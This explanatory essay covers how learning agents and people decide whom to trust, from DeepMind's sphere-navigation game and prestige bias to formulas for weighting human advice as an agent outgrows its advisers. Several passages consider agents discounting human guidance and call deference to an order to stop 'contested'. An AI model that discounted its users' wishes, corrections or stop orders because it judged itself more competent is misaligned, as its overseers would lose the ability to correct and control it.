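# Selective trust in demonstrators, and agents that learn to discount human guidance

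## What it means for an agent to learn from demonstrators and to doubt them

An agent that learns from others has to judge which of them to follow. Children face this problem with adults, and computer programs increasingly face it with the people who train them. Researchers often study this judgement in machines using a small navigation game, which leaves out most of the context it would have in real life.

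*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes the version built at Google DeepMind. An agent moves about a simulated landscape that contains several coloured spheres. It has to visit them in a repeating order that nothing in the landscape shows. Entering the next correct sphere earns one point, and entering a wrong one loses one. The first sphere always earns a point, whichever it is. The program draws a new order at random for every round, so remembering earlier rounds does not help. An order also counts when the agent runs it backwards, so an agent guessing blindly among n spheres has a 2/(n − 1)! chance of picking a correct order, which is one in three with four spheres, one in twelve with five, and one in sixty with six.

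Another figure moves through the same landscape as the agent, going from sphere to sphere as if it knew the order. The agent can follow it, collect the points, and carry on alone once the other figure has gone. Whether following is wise depends on whether the figure has the right order, which the agent cannot see. The figure may instead be guessing, or collecting points under a different order.

A *demonstrator* is a person or agent whose behaviour a learner can observe and may copy. *Guidance* is any input from others that could change what an agent does, whether a demonstration, a piece of advice, a rating, an instruction or a correction. A source's *reliability* is how often its guidance is right for the learner's purpose. *Selective trust* means giving sources different weight according to how reliable they appear. *Discounting* a source means giving its guidance less weight than before,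 or none.

### Reinforcement learning, imitation learning and social learning

The agent in the game learns by reinforcement learning, which Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error: the program adapts its behaviour to what happens when it acts. A numerical score, the reward, measures success. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard mathematics. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each situation s, and its value in that situation is the total reward it can expect to collect from then on:

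V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total discounted reward.

Nobody tells the agent which actions are good, so it has to try some whose results it does not know. This is exploration, and it competes with exploitation, the use of actions the agent has already found to bring reward. Balancing the two is hard when rewards are rare or misleading, because the agent may have to give up a small, certain gain for many steps before it finds a better strategy. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier report on the DeepMind experiments, notes that reinforcement learners in such problems tend to get stuck on a poor strategy. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) reports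 this in the original, flat version of the game, where each error carried a penalty of 1.5 points. Agents that trained alone learned to touch one goal, take the guaranteed point and stop.

A developer who knew the right order could spare the agent all this by showing it. Imitation learning trains a policy on recorded examples of an expert's behaviour, and Borsa and colleagues distinguish two main forms. Behaviour cloning fits the policy directly to these examples, so the learner does what the expert did in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the examples to infer the reward the expert seems to have been pursuing, then trains the learner on that reward. Both usually need the expert's situations and actions in a form that matches the learner's own. The inverse method also needs assumptions about the shape of the reward, and small mistakes in the inferred reward can grow when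 the learner plans with it.

Ndousse and colleagues stress that the developer must decide in advance which task matters, who counts as an expert at it, and what to record. The developer has therefore decided whom to trust before the learner sees its first example. A policy trained purely by behaviour cloning cannot discover that its expert was wrong, because its training measures only how well it matches the expert.

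In social learning, the learner makes that decision. Social learning means learning from the behaviour or statements of others instead of from one's own trial and error. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the agent shares a world with demonstrators but is rewarded only for its own performance, not for resembling them. The agent need not imitate them. Borsa and colleagues take from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes a distinction between imitation, in which an animal learns a behaviour by watching another, and non-imitative social learning, in which it learns something about its surroundings. Fish, for example, already know how to eat, but they can find safe feeding grounds by noticing where others of their kind gather.

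This freedom also lets a learner use demonstrators that no developer would choose as teachers. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) argues that agents who are good at only part of a task can still be useful, because a social learner is not tied to a demonstrator's policy and can learn the good part without copying the rest.

Borsa and colleagues show that the best policy for an agent that can see a teacher is worth at least as much as the best policy for one that cannot, provided the teacher neither changes the learner's world nor affects its reward. This holds because the agent can always ignore the teacher. But training may not find the best policy. A teacher is one more thing to observe, and when it is useless, the learner has to learn from reward alone to ignore it.

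### What guidance can carry

The game makes guidance look simpler than it is. In the game, the demonstrator conveys only *how to do a task*, and the scoring is never in question. Outside the game, people also tell machines *what they want done*, and sometimes *to stop or change course*.

A slightly extended example from Silver and Sutton separates guidance about method from guidance about what someone wants. An assistant program proposes a cake recipe, and a professional baker reads it and marks it down. The baker is giving guidance about method, based on a prediction that the recipe will make a bad cake, and that prediction may be false. A customer who eats the cake and reports not liking it is giving guidance about what they want. No advance in the science of baking could refute that report, though a customer might misreport out of politeness. Silver and Sutton draw a different distinction,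 between human judgements made before an action's consequences are known and reports made after. The two distinctions differ because a customer who asks in advance for a cake without nuts hasn't tasted anything yet but is still the authority on the order.

Suppose someone in the kitchen shouts to turn the oven off. They may know something about baking, have changed their mind about the cake, or have seen smoke. They don't say why, and whether a capable agent should wait for a reason before obeying is a separate dispute.

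An agent's growing competence affects each kind of guidance differently. An agent that bakes better than the baker has less to gain from the baker's advice, but its skill does not make it the authority on what the customer likes. Obeying the order to stop is a matter of deference, which means letting a human's decision stand when the agent's own estimate favors a different one. The effect of competence on deference is contested.

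### Reasons for distrust, and ways of misplacing it

A source can be unreliable because of its competence or its intent. The demonstrator among the spheres may not know the order, or it may know the order and have a different goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues address both possibilities when they propose training agents alongside "noisy experts" and alongside experts whose objectives differ from the learner's. Different objectives need not be hostile. Ndousse and colleagues compare their demonstrators to other drivers on a road, who have no interest in teaching anyone and may or may not drive well. In the extreme case, the source wants the learner to go wrong.

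The distinction between incompetence and deception matters because they affect a demonstrator's record differently. Incompetence is usually limited to particular subjects (a poor navigator may be an excellent cook), and past results reveal it fairly well. A deceiver can demonstrate correctly for as long as that suits it, building up a good record to exploit later. Still, a source that is systematically wrong, an *anti-expert*, can be more useful than one that errs at random, because a learner that has recognised it can at least rule out whatever it recommends.

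Signs of success are evidence of a demonstrator's competence but not much evidence of its aims. In Ndousse and colleagues' game, each agent turns from red to blue as it collects reward and goes back to red when it incurs a penalty. They modelled the colours on *prestige bias*, the tendency to copy individuals whom others respect or who show signs of success. Blue is a good cue in that game because the same scoring rule applies to every agent. If a demonstrator were scored under a different rule, it could be bright blue and still lead its followers steadily into penalties.

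Honest and able sources can also share the same errors. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the human reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. An agent trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Comparing the experts of either period with one another would have exposed few of their shared errors. People found better explanations by making hypotheses and testing them against the world.

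A learner can trust a demonstrator too much or too little. The DeepMind agent trusted too much. When a bot showed it an incorrect route, the agent followed and kept to that route after the bot had gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which it had met only near-perfect experts. Relying too much on a demonstrator can hurt a learner even when the demonstrator is right. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), every kind of social learner beat the best solitary learner while an expert was present. When the experimenters removed the expert, one kind did worse than a comparable learner that had never had an expert to watch, apparently because it had no sound estimate of what lay beyond the expert's usual paths. Learners that had built the social information into their own estimates of value maintained their performance.

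Trusting too little has less dramatic effects. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained one version of their agent without the extra signal that encourages it to track the expert's position. That version ignored the expert and scored nothing. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), which uses a richer game, new agents did no better beside an expert than alone, although the expert was completing almost 16 achievements per episode. That result may not show distrust, because a learner cannot copy a demonstrator it cannot see, and the paper goes on to examine whether the agents were within sight of each other at all.

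Reward is better at correcting an agent that follows a bad guide than one that ignores a good guide. An agent that follows a bad guide is penalized and, as Ndousse and colleagues point out, can learn to avoid that guide if it is still training. The DeepMind agent met its bad guide after training, when its network no longer changed. An agent that ignores a good guide receives no comparable signal, because it never sees the score it would have earned by following. Ndousse and colleagues' plain reinforcement learners, for example, settled for a single goal even with experts circling beside them.

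### Why the question grows sharper

When a system learns mainly from human examples and ratings, its developers can treat people as the standard and worry chiefly about choosing good ones. Silver and Sutton argue that the era of such systems is ending. A program that learns from human ratings, they say, cannot find strategies that the raters fail to appreciate, so the raters' judgement limits its performance. They propose that agents learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand human-made proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program.

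Part of this is a forecast, and Silver has a stake in it. He cofounded Ineffable Intelligence, a $5 billion start-up that aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). But the consequence for trust holds even if only part of the forecast comes true. An agent with plentiful results of its own can compare them with what its demonstrators do, and on some tasks its own results will be better.

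Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods. But they also think learning from experience could make agents safer. An agent could notice that its behaviour is causing concern and change it, and users' feedback could correct a badly chosen reward before it does great harm, though they admit there is no guarantee. Both remedies also depend on the agent still giving weight to human objections after it has learned to do without human advice on method.

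In mathematics, the comparison already goes against most advisers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that, working with the company's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Mathematicians do not yet understand how the proof works. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. An expert's impression of whether a step in such an argument is valid now counts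 for very little beside the checker's result.

Human advice on method still had some value. According to Alpöge's account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the process.

An earlier attempt on the same problem separated method from aim far more clearly. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and then mostly sent variants of "keep going". The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised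 the proven lower bound on the proportion of the zeta function's zeros that lie where Riemann placed them from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped the model get past its initial scepticism. A model that weighed all of Sumner's messages by his skill in number theory might well have stopped after the first 650 failures.

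## How people choose whom to copy and whom to doubt

Like the agent among the spheres, people can rarely measure another person's skill and cannot see their intentions. Anthropologists have mostly studied how learners find someone worth copying, while psychologists have studied how listeners avoid believing falsehoods.

### Copying the respected

Suppose a young hunter wants to learn from the best hunter in camp. A few days of watching won't be enough to tell who that is, because large animals are scattered and much of what anyone brings home depends on luck. But the older members of the camp have been watching for years, and they treat some hunters with more respect than others. The young hunter can avoid years of watching by copying the hunters they respect.

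Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, proposed that the habit of copying people whom others defer to evolved in stages. Natural selection first favoured learners who copied the most successful people they could find. Learners then began to flatter and defer to skilled people in return for access to them. Once enough people did this, newcomers could work out whom to copy by seeing who received deference. Henrich and Gil-White define prestige as deference that people give freely, and distinguish it from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it.

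The shortcut is imprecise because a learner cannot tell whether a hunter owes his success to his tracking, his bows or even his sleep. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, explain that the theory therefore predicts broad copying, which sometimes includes a useless charm or tattoo. It also predicts that prestigious people will have influence outside their own field, so prestige bias can mislead people when a famous athlete gives medical advice. The original paper is inconsistent on this point. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, quote a passage from it saying that someone who respects a friend's computer skills need not respect the hockey player that friend admires.

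Copying respected people only makes sense if they are more skilled, and Jiménez and Mesoudi found only inconclusive evidence that they are. The clearest support comes from a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, which tested skill directly. Men with a high reputation as hunters did better on tests of aim, bow strength and knowledge of animal calls, but not eyesight. Two studies in Fiji measured skill by asking people which others seemed knowledgeable or successful, which is close to measuring reputation again. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one team found no link between a man's knowledge of medicinal plants and how often others named him as important. But 72% of the nominations went to men with formal positions, so the team may have measured power more than prestige.

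Another study of the Tsimane found that respect can outlast the usefulness of a skill. Good hunters were still respected, but a man's influence at village meetings now came from schooling and fluent Spanish rather than hunting ability.

Experiments on whether people copy prestigious people have also given mixed results. Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi had participants design virtual arrowheads and showed them made-up figures for how long other players had looked at each design. Participants favoured the designs with longer viewing times, even when they could see the designs' real scores. But Acerbi and Tehrani found that people liked a quotation no better when it was attributed to Vincent van Gogh than to an invented "Winston Perkins". Jiménez and Mesoudi suspect that prestige matters more when a task is hard and people have something to gain by getting it right.

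In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) let prestige develop during the experiment instead of using fictional cues. They gave 269 people, in small online groups, a 100-question quiz. On each question, players could answer or copy another player's answer, and in the second round they could look up how often each person had been copied in the first. Players used this count if the first-round copiers had been able to see scores, but showed no preference for it if those copiers had seen only random ID numbers. When scores were available, players preferred them to the count.

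The 2021 experiment used the same quiz to test whether prestige in one field carries over to another. The quiz covered geography, art history, languages and estimating weights. When players could choose which kind of prestige to consult, they overwhelmingly chose prestige earned on the current topic over prestige earned on another topic or on the whole quiz. They preferred prestige from another topic to random ID numbers, but when those were the only two options they usually answered for themselves, copying on 7% of questions, compared with 14% to 20% in the other conditions.

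These results suggest that people are more discriminating than the athlete example implies, and Jiménez and Mesoudi call the evidence for celebrities' influence outside their fields anecdotal. Success in one field can also be a reasonable guide to ability in another. In the 2021 quiz, first-round art scores predicted second-round geography scores slightly better than first-round geography scores did (the correlations were 0.55 and 0.47). Brand and colleagues argue that much depends on whether people know which skills go together. Someone with no scientific training, for example, may treat a biologist as an authority on physics. People can also be misled by prestige within the relevant field. In exploratory results that Jiménez and Mesoudi report from their own work, anti-vaccination messages had particular influence on people's decisions when they came from doctors.

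### Checking the speaker and the message

Prestige helps a learner choose a source but gives little protection against one that lies. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms to guard against deception, which check a speaker's competence, honesty and message before the listener believes it. They call this *epistemic vigilance* and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also loosely monitor where others are going and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly.

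Sperber and colleagues think dishonesty, more than incompetence, made vigilance necessary. They point out that other people are wrong no more often than we are, since "we" and "they" are the same people, and that others know things we don't. If honest error were the only risk, we might benefit from believing everyone. But a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly, and sometimes the speaker does best by deceiving.

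Listeners have to judge both a source's competence and benevolence, which vary with the subject and the occasion. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging people this finely takes effort, so listeners often fall back on general impressions. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as others did with unlimited time (correlation 0.73). Quick judgements can agree and still be wrong. People are also poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, including lies told by three-year-olds.

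Listeners check the content of a message against what they already believe. According to Sperber and colleagues, this takes little effort because understanding a sentence already brings the relevant beliefs to mind. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses the report. If Gil looks about 22 but says he is 29, the listener accepts his word. The decision is harder when a trusted source contradicts a confident belief, because the listener has to give up some confidence in one of them.

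A listener who doesn't fully trust a speaker can still evaluate the speaker's argument on its own merits. A logical proof, for example, deserves belief whoever presents it.

*How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (Mercier, 2021) draws the strong conclusion that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or gives good reasons, and that this leaves them largely immune to mass persuasion. Mercier also worked on the 2010 paper. Well-known experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to show instead that people believe a statement first and doubt it only with further effort. Participants were told, for example, that "a Monishna is a star" in the Hopi language, and then saw a signal indicating whether the statement was true. Those who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. But participants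 had little reason to care whether such statements were true. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

Boyer, in *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, challenges Mercier's conclusion by describing a community of believers who exclude dissenters and will barely talk to a neutral observer. He suggests that in such circumstances people's usual vigilance gives way to recklessness. Sperber and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that people may profess some beliefs mainly to show which group they belong to. Another objection is that rejecting whatever clashes with one's beliefs helps only if those beliefs are sound. Someone who starts out wrong will use the same check to reject good guidance, and so can be hard to fool but still misinformed.

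Sperber and colleagues admit that vigilance works poorly across a whole population. A widely held opinion is strong evidence only if people reached it independently, and usually many of them got it from each other. Similarly, if newcomers defer to someone because others do, that person's prestige can keep growing without anyone checking it. Players in the 2020 quiz avoided this mistake, but they had taken part in the first round and knew what the copiers had been able to see, whereas people rarely know that much about how a celebrity became famous.

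Children begin to make these judgements early. In the standard test, introduced by Koenig, Clément and Harris, one adult names familiar objects correctly and another misnames them, calling a spoon a duck, for example. Both then name an unfamiliar object, and young children consistently adopt the accurate adult's name. Children may still turn to an inaccurate adult when there is no alternative. In *How does the reliability of a model affect children's choice to learn*, Turner, Giraldeau and Flynn (2017) showed three- and five-year-olds a single adult, then gave them a puzzle box and asked whether they wanted to try it themselves or watch that adult first. After seeing the adult make mistakes, 70% asked to watch, compared with 51% after an accurate performance. In a second experiment, children offered a choice between the unreliable adult and a stranger picked the stranger. Bad guidance seems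 to have made the children want better guidance rather than rely on themselves.

### When copying helps everyone

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers used a simple model to show that copying need not raise a population's average success. Others called the result Rogers' paradox, because many theories credit social learning with the success of the human species.

A worked example shows how this happens. Suppose that knowing the right way to find food is worth 10 points and that working it out alone costs 3, so an individual learner earns 7. A copier pays nothing and imitates a random member of the previous generation. Between one generation and the next there is a one-in-ten chance that the environment changes and every old method stops working. A lone copier among individual learners is right 90% of the time and earns 9 points on average, so copying spreads. As it spreads, however, copiers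 increasingly imitate other copiers, whose methods may predate the last change. If a share *p* of the population copies, a copier's chance *q* of being right settles at the value that satisfies

q = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + pq]

When copiers make up about 74% of the population, *q* has fallen to 0.7 and a copier also earns 7 points. Neither way of learning now has an advantage, so the proportion of copiers stops changing, and everyone earns the same as they would have if nobody had ever copied.

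The paradox disappears if people copy selectively. Suppose copiers can tell when a method has stopped working, and look for a new one only then. A population of these copiers always ends up with a working method and loses 3 points to the search in only one generation out of ten, so it averages 9.7 points. Checking may also lose points, but the population still does better as long as that loss is below 2.7 points. This is one reason Turner and colleagues and other researchers look for the rules learners use to decide when and whom to copy.

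Luke Rendell and colleagues set such rules against each other in a computer tournament and published the results in 2010. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for surviving in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed over time. In each round an agent could try a new behaviour, observe others with some risk of error, or use a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff. Agents that earned more left more offspring, which inherited their strategy.

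The winner was *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. It learned almost entirely by observing, and it gave older information less weight. Strategies that relied heavily on observing did well even when trying things out carried no greater penalty than observing. Rendell and colleagues attribute this to agents usually performing the best behaviour they knew, so that most of the bad options were already filtered out of what observers saw. Discountmachine was selective about when to learn and how long to rely on what it had learned, but it could not pick out skilled agents to watch. Every agent earned the same payoff from the same behaviour, so what was best for the demonstrator was good for the observer too.

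### Underweighting advice

Given how well copying can pay, one would expect people to welcome advice, but in laboratory experiments they usually take too little of it. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, in work published in 2000, asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimate and let them revise their own. The weight *w* that a participant gives to their own opinion follows from

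final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × advice

Someone who guesses 1850, sees an adviser's guess of 1870 and settles on 1856 gives their own guess a weight (*w*) of 0.7 and the adviser's 0.3. Yaniv and Kleinberger found roughly these weights on average. Their participants did adjust to the quality of the advice, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, weighting them equally minimizes the expected squared error. A *w* of 0.7 raises that error by 16%, whereas ignoring the adviser doubles it. The average participant therefore lost little accuracy, though the average may include people who ignored the advice completely. The bias is common. In a 2021 review of five kinds of experiment, Olivier Morin and colleagues counted 45 studies in which people made too little use of information from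 others and four in which they made too much.

Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. In *Trust Issues*, Lee, Chirkov and colleagues suggest that the caution may come from everyday life, where people want different things, whereas experimenters usually give the participant and the demonstrator the same goal. For example, a friend's film recommendation is a reason to see the film if the friend has similar taste, and a reason to avoid it if the friend's taste is reliably the opposite. People who are used to such differences may carry some of their caution into a laboratory, where it only lowers their scores.

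Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of learning with an agent that searched a grid of 121 squares for high rewards. The agent could see the choices and rewards of three peers, whose rewards correlated with its own at +0.6, 0 and −0.6. It started by assuming no correlation with any of them, then moved its estimate for each peer 5% of the way towards the latest evidence after every choice. Within 30 choices it was earning nearly as much as an agent that had known the correlations from the start. An older model could only treat a peer's results as more or less noisy. Even with the noise set correctly for each peer, it earned about the same as an agent that ignored its peers, partly because it could not learn from the peer whose rewards were negatively correlated with its own.

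The simulations show that it is useful to learn whose preferences match one's own, but they do not show that this is why people underweight advice. A historical date is the same for everyone, so differences in taste give no reason to doubt an adviser's estimate of it. For the explanation to cover such cases, people must be discounting advice out of habit, even where preferences are irrelevant. One way to test this would be to tell participants that an adviser shares their goal and see whether they give the advice more weight.

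There is better evidence that people consider others' goals when choosing whom to imitate. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023), 150 adults collected coloured gems in a simple computer game, where different colours were worth different amounts to different players. Participants first watched two simulated players choose gems. When the gems were hidden and only the players' directions were visible, 63 of 72 participants (87.5%) followed the player whose preferences matched their own. With new gems of unknown value, 69% and then 76% followed the same player. A separate group had to choose between two strangers, knowing only which of the original players each resembled. Two thirds followed the better match on the first attempt, but only 53% did on the second, which is no better than chance. Some may have been curious about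 the gem they had passed up, and many seem to have been confused or unmotivated, since 53 of the 150 participants mentioned choosing at random.

### Where the comparison with machines holds

Programs, like people, can spread outdated behaviour by copying without checking, and a skilled demonstrator with different goals can mislead either. Researchers have therefore given game-playing agents artificial prestige cues and tested language models for vigilance.

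The people in the gem game were collecting points for themselves, so they had good reason to ignore a player who wanted other gems. But a program that works for someone else is supposed to satisfy that person's preferences. If it discounted the user because their wishes didn't match its own reward, it would defeat that purpose.

The comparison between people and learning agents is weakest where abilities differ greatly. Human vigilance evolved among people of roughly equal ability, and Sperber and colleagues argue for relying on others' competence on the assumption that others err no more often than we do. An agent errs far more often than its demonstrators at the start of training, and may err far less often by the end. Habits that work among equals can then increase the agent's error. A person who gives an equally good adviser 30% of the weight does much better than someone who takes no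 advice. But if the adviser's typical error were ten times the agent's own, the same 30% would make the agent's expected squared error more than nine times as large as if it ignored the advice.

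## How much weight a source of guidance deserves

An agent whose typical error is a tenth of its adviser's should give the adviser about 1% of the weight, far less than the 30% that people tend to give. The 1% figure applies when both are estimating the same quantity and neither decides the answer. It therefore suits guidance about how to do a task, but not a request such as the one for a cake without nuts.

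### Combining two estimates

Suppose a navigation program and a driver who knows the area each estimate how long a journey will take. The program can combine the two estimates with a weighted average, as in the advice experiments, but here *w* is the weight on the driver's estimate and 1 − *w* is the weight on the program's own.

Let σ_h be the human's typical error and σ_a the agent's. (Strictly, these are standard deviations, their squares are variances, and each party's errors average out to zero.) If the two parties' errors are independent, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

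w²σ_h² + (1 − w)²σ_a²

Raising *w* lets in more of the human's error and less of the agent's. The total is smallest when a small change in *w* adds as much of one as it removes of the other, which happens when wσ_h² = (1 − w)σ_a². Solving for *w* gives

w = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_h²)

The human's weight is the agent's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the human's typical error is 1 and the agent's is 2, the human's weight is 0.80. As the agent's error falls to 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the human's weight falls to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.01. It never reaches zero, because an independent estimate always contains some information that the agent lacks.

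That information may still not be worth collecting. The best *w* also equals the share of the agent's expected squared error that listening removes, so at a weight of 0.01, listening reduces that error by only 1%. The burden of asking the driver could easily outweigh that benefit.

The human's errors may also be biased in one direction. If the driver always guesses ten minutes too low and this bias is known, the program can add ten minutes to each guess. Otherwise, it should give the driver's guesses less weight, because the square of the bias adds to their expected squared error.

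### When both make the same mistakes

If neither the driver nor the program has heard about some roadworks, both will guess too low. The correlation *r* measures how far their errors go together, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives the best weights for correlated errors, which physicists use to combine results from different experiments. The human's weight becomes

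w = (σ_a² − rσ_aσ_h) / (σ_a² + σ_h² − 2rσ_aσ_h)

This weight reaches zero when the agent's error equals *r* times the human's. If the correlation *r* is 0.5, an agent twice as accurate as the human gains nothing from averaging in the human's estimate.

| Agent's typical error (human's = 1) | Human's weight, r = 0 | Human's weight, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
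| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The negative weight in the last row means that the agent should move its estimate away from the human's. Suppose the program's error is half the driver's and the correlation is 0.8, which makes the driver's weight −1/3. The program estimates 60 minutes and the driver estimates 48. When the program's estimate is too low, the driver's is usually even lower, so the driver's lower estimate suggests that both are too low. The best combined estimate is 64 minutes.

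Using a human's estimate this way is risky because the agent has to know the correlation accurately. If the errors in this example were independent, the weight of −1/3 would more than double the program's expected squared error compared with ignoring the driver. The opposite mistake, assuming independence when the correlation is 0.8, would raise it by only 31%. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that methods that ignored correlations did better in large comparisons than methods that tried to estimate them. It also describes a study in which forbidding negative weights worked at least as well as simple averaging.

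A human can therefore stay useful to a much better agent by making different mistakes from the agent's. Hong, Lamberson and Page (2021) expect this to become harder. They argue in *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* that as algorithms take in more of the information people use, the algorithms' predictions become more accurate and more correlated with human ones, and each change lowers the best weight to give the human's prediction. They suggest that people could respond by looking for information the algorithms don't have. They also expect people to keep adding value in unusual cases, where past data mislead the algorithm.

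### Yes-or-no advice

An agent can't average answers to a question such as whether a bridge is open. It can, however, work out how much each answer should change its odds. If a source is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is true, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source adds

log(p / (1 − p))

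to the case for its answer. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that a vote with these weights is the best possible rule when the sources err independently and the voters' reliabilities are known. In natural logarithms, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One 90% source therefore outvotes five 60% sources, but not six.

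When a question has only two possible answers, a source that is right half the time has no weight, and one that is right less often has negative weight. A source that is right 10% of the time is therefore as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, provided the agent knows which it is dealing with. This doesn't hold when there are more answers, because knowing that one of six routes is wrong still leaves five.

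Yes-or-no advice also differs from numerical advice because a small weight always shifts an average a little, but an adviser can change a yes-or-no decision only if their weight exceeds the agent's own confidence. In log-odds, someone who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. An agent that is 99% sure has a confidence of 4.60, so it will decide the same way whatever they say. If it is only 60% sure, it will follow their advice.

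Agents can learn from reward alone how much weight a source deserves. In *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) simulated agents that saw a strong or weak hint about which of two actions would be rewarded, and in some cases also saw another agent's choice. Under some conditions, the agents learned to copy the other agent when their own hint was weak. Across the conditions tested, learning together raised rewards by up to 14% over learning alone.

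In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested how much people could improve the judgments of language models that were more accurate than they were. Both had to tell real neuroscience abstracts from versions with altered results, and the researchers weighted each answer by how confident its source was. Adding a person improved all seven possible combinations of three versions of Llama 2 (released in 2023). A person also helped a model more than a second model did, since the models tended to find the same questions hard. When the researchers ignored confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

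The models in that experiment were only slightly better than the people. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose these models and the easier comparison because a far better partner might leave people nothing to add. The result shows that people who are somewhat less accurate than a model can help, but not how long this will last as models improve.

An agent must also recognise when it is unsure. Hong and colleagues describe a control system on Boeing's 737 Max that judged the plane's angle from a single sensor. In two crashes the sensor was damaged, and the system pushed the nose down each time the pilots raised it. They also describe a Google balloon flying to Peru. Its engineers kept correcting the guidance system for steering off course, until they realised that it was zigzagging to use the wind, as sailors do. Because the pilots were right and the engineers were wrong, no fixed weight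 on human guidance would have worked in both cases.

### Learning reliability from a track record

So far the agent has known how reliable each source is. Usually it has to estimate this from the source's record. The beta-binomial rule does so by starting every source with a small imaginary record, for example one right answer and one wrong answer, and adding real results as they come in:

estimated p = (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

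An unknown source starts with an estimated reliability of 0.5, which rises to 0.83 after 9 right answers out of 10 and to 0.89 after 90 out of 100. The imaginary answers matter most when the record is short. A source that has been right three times out of three gets an estimated reliability of 0.8 and a weight of 1.39, whereas without the imaginary answers it would get a reliability of 1 and an infinite weight. An agent with good reason to trust or suspect a source can start it with a different imaginary record.

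As the record grows, each new result changes the estimate less. A first mistake after 9 right answers lowers the estimate from 0.91 to 0.83, whereas a first mistake after 90 lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.98. This steadiness is useful if the source's reliability is constant. If the reliability changes, the agent will be slow to notice, and a source that builds trust in order to betray it can exploit the delay.

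One remedy is to gradually reduce the weight of old results. If the agent multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new result, the whole record never counts for more than ten answers. For numerical estimates, *Forecast combinations* describes similar methods that weight forecasters by their recent squared errors. These methods adapt to change, but they make the weights noisier and work poorly when nothing is changing. An agent that is still learning has particular reason to discount its own old results, because its early mistakes are a poor guide to its current accuracy.

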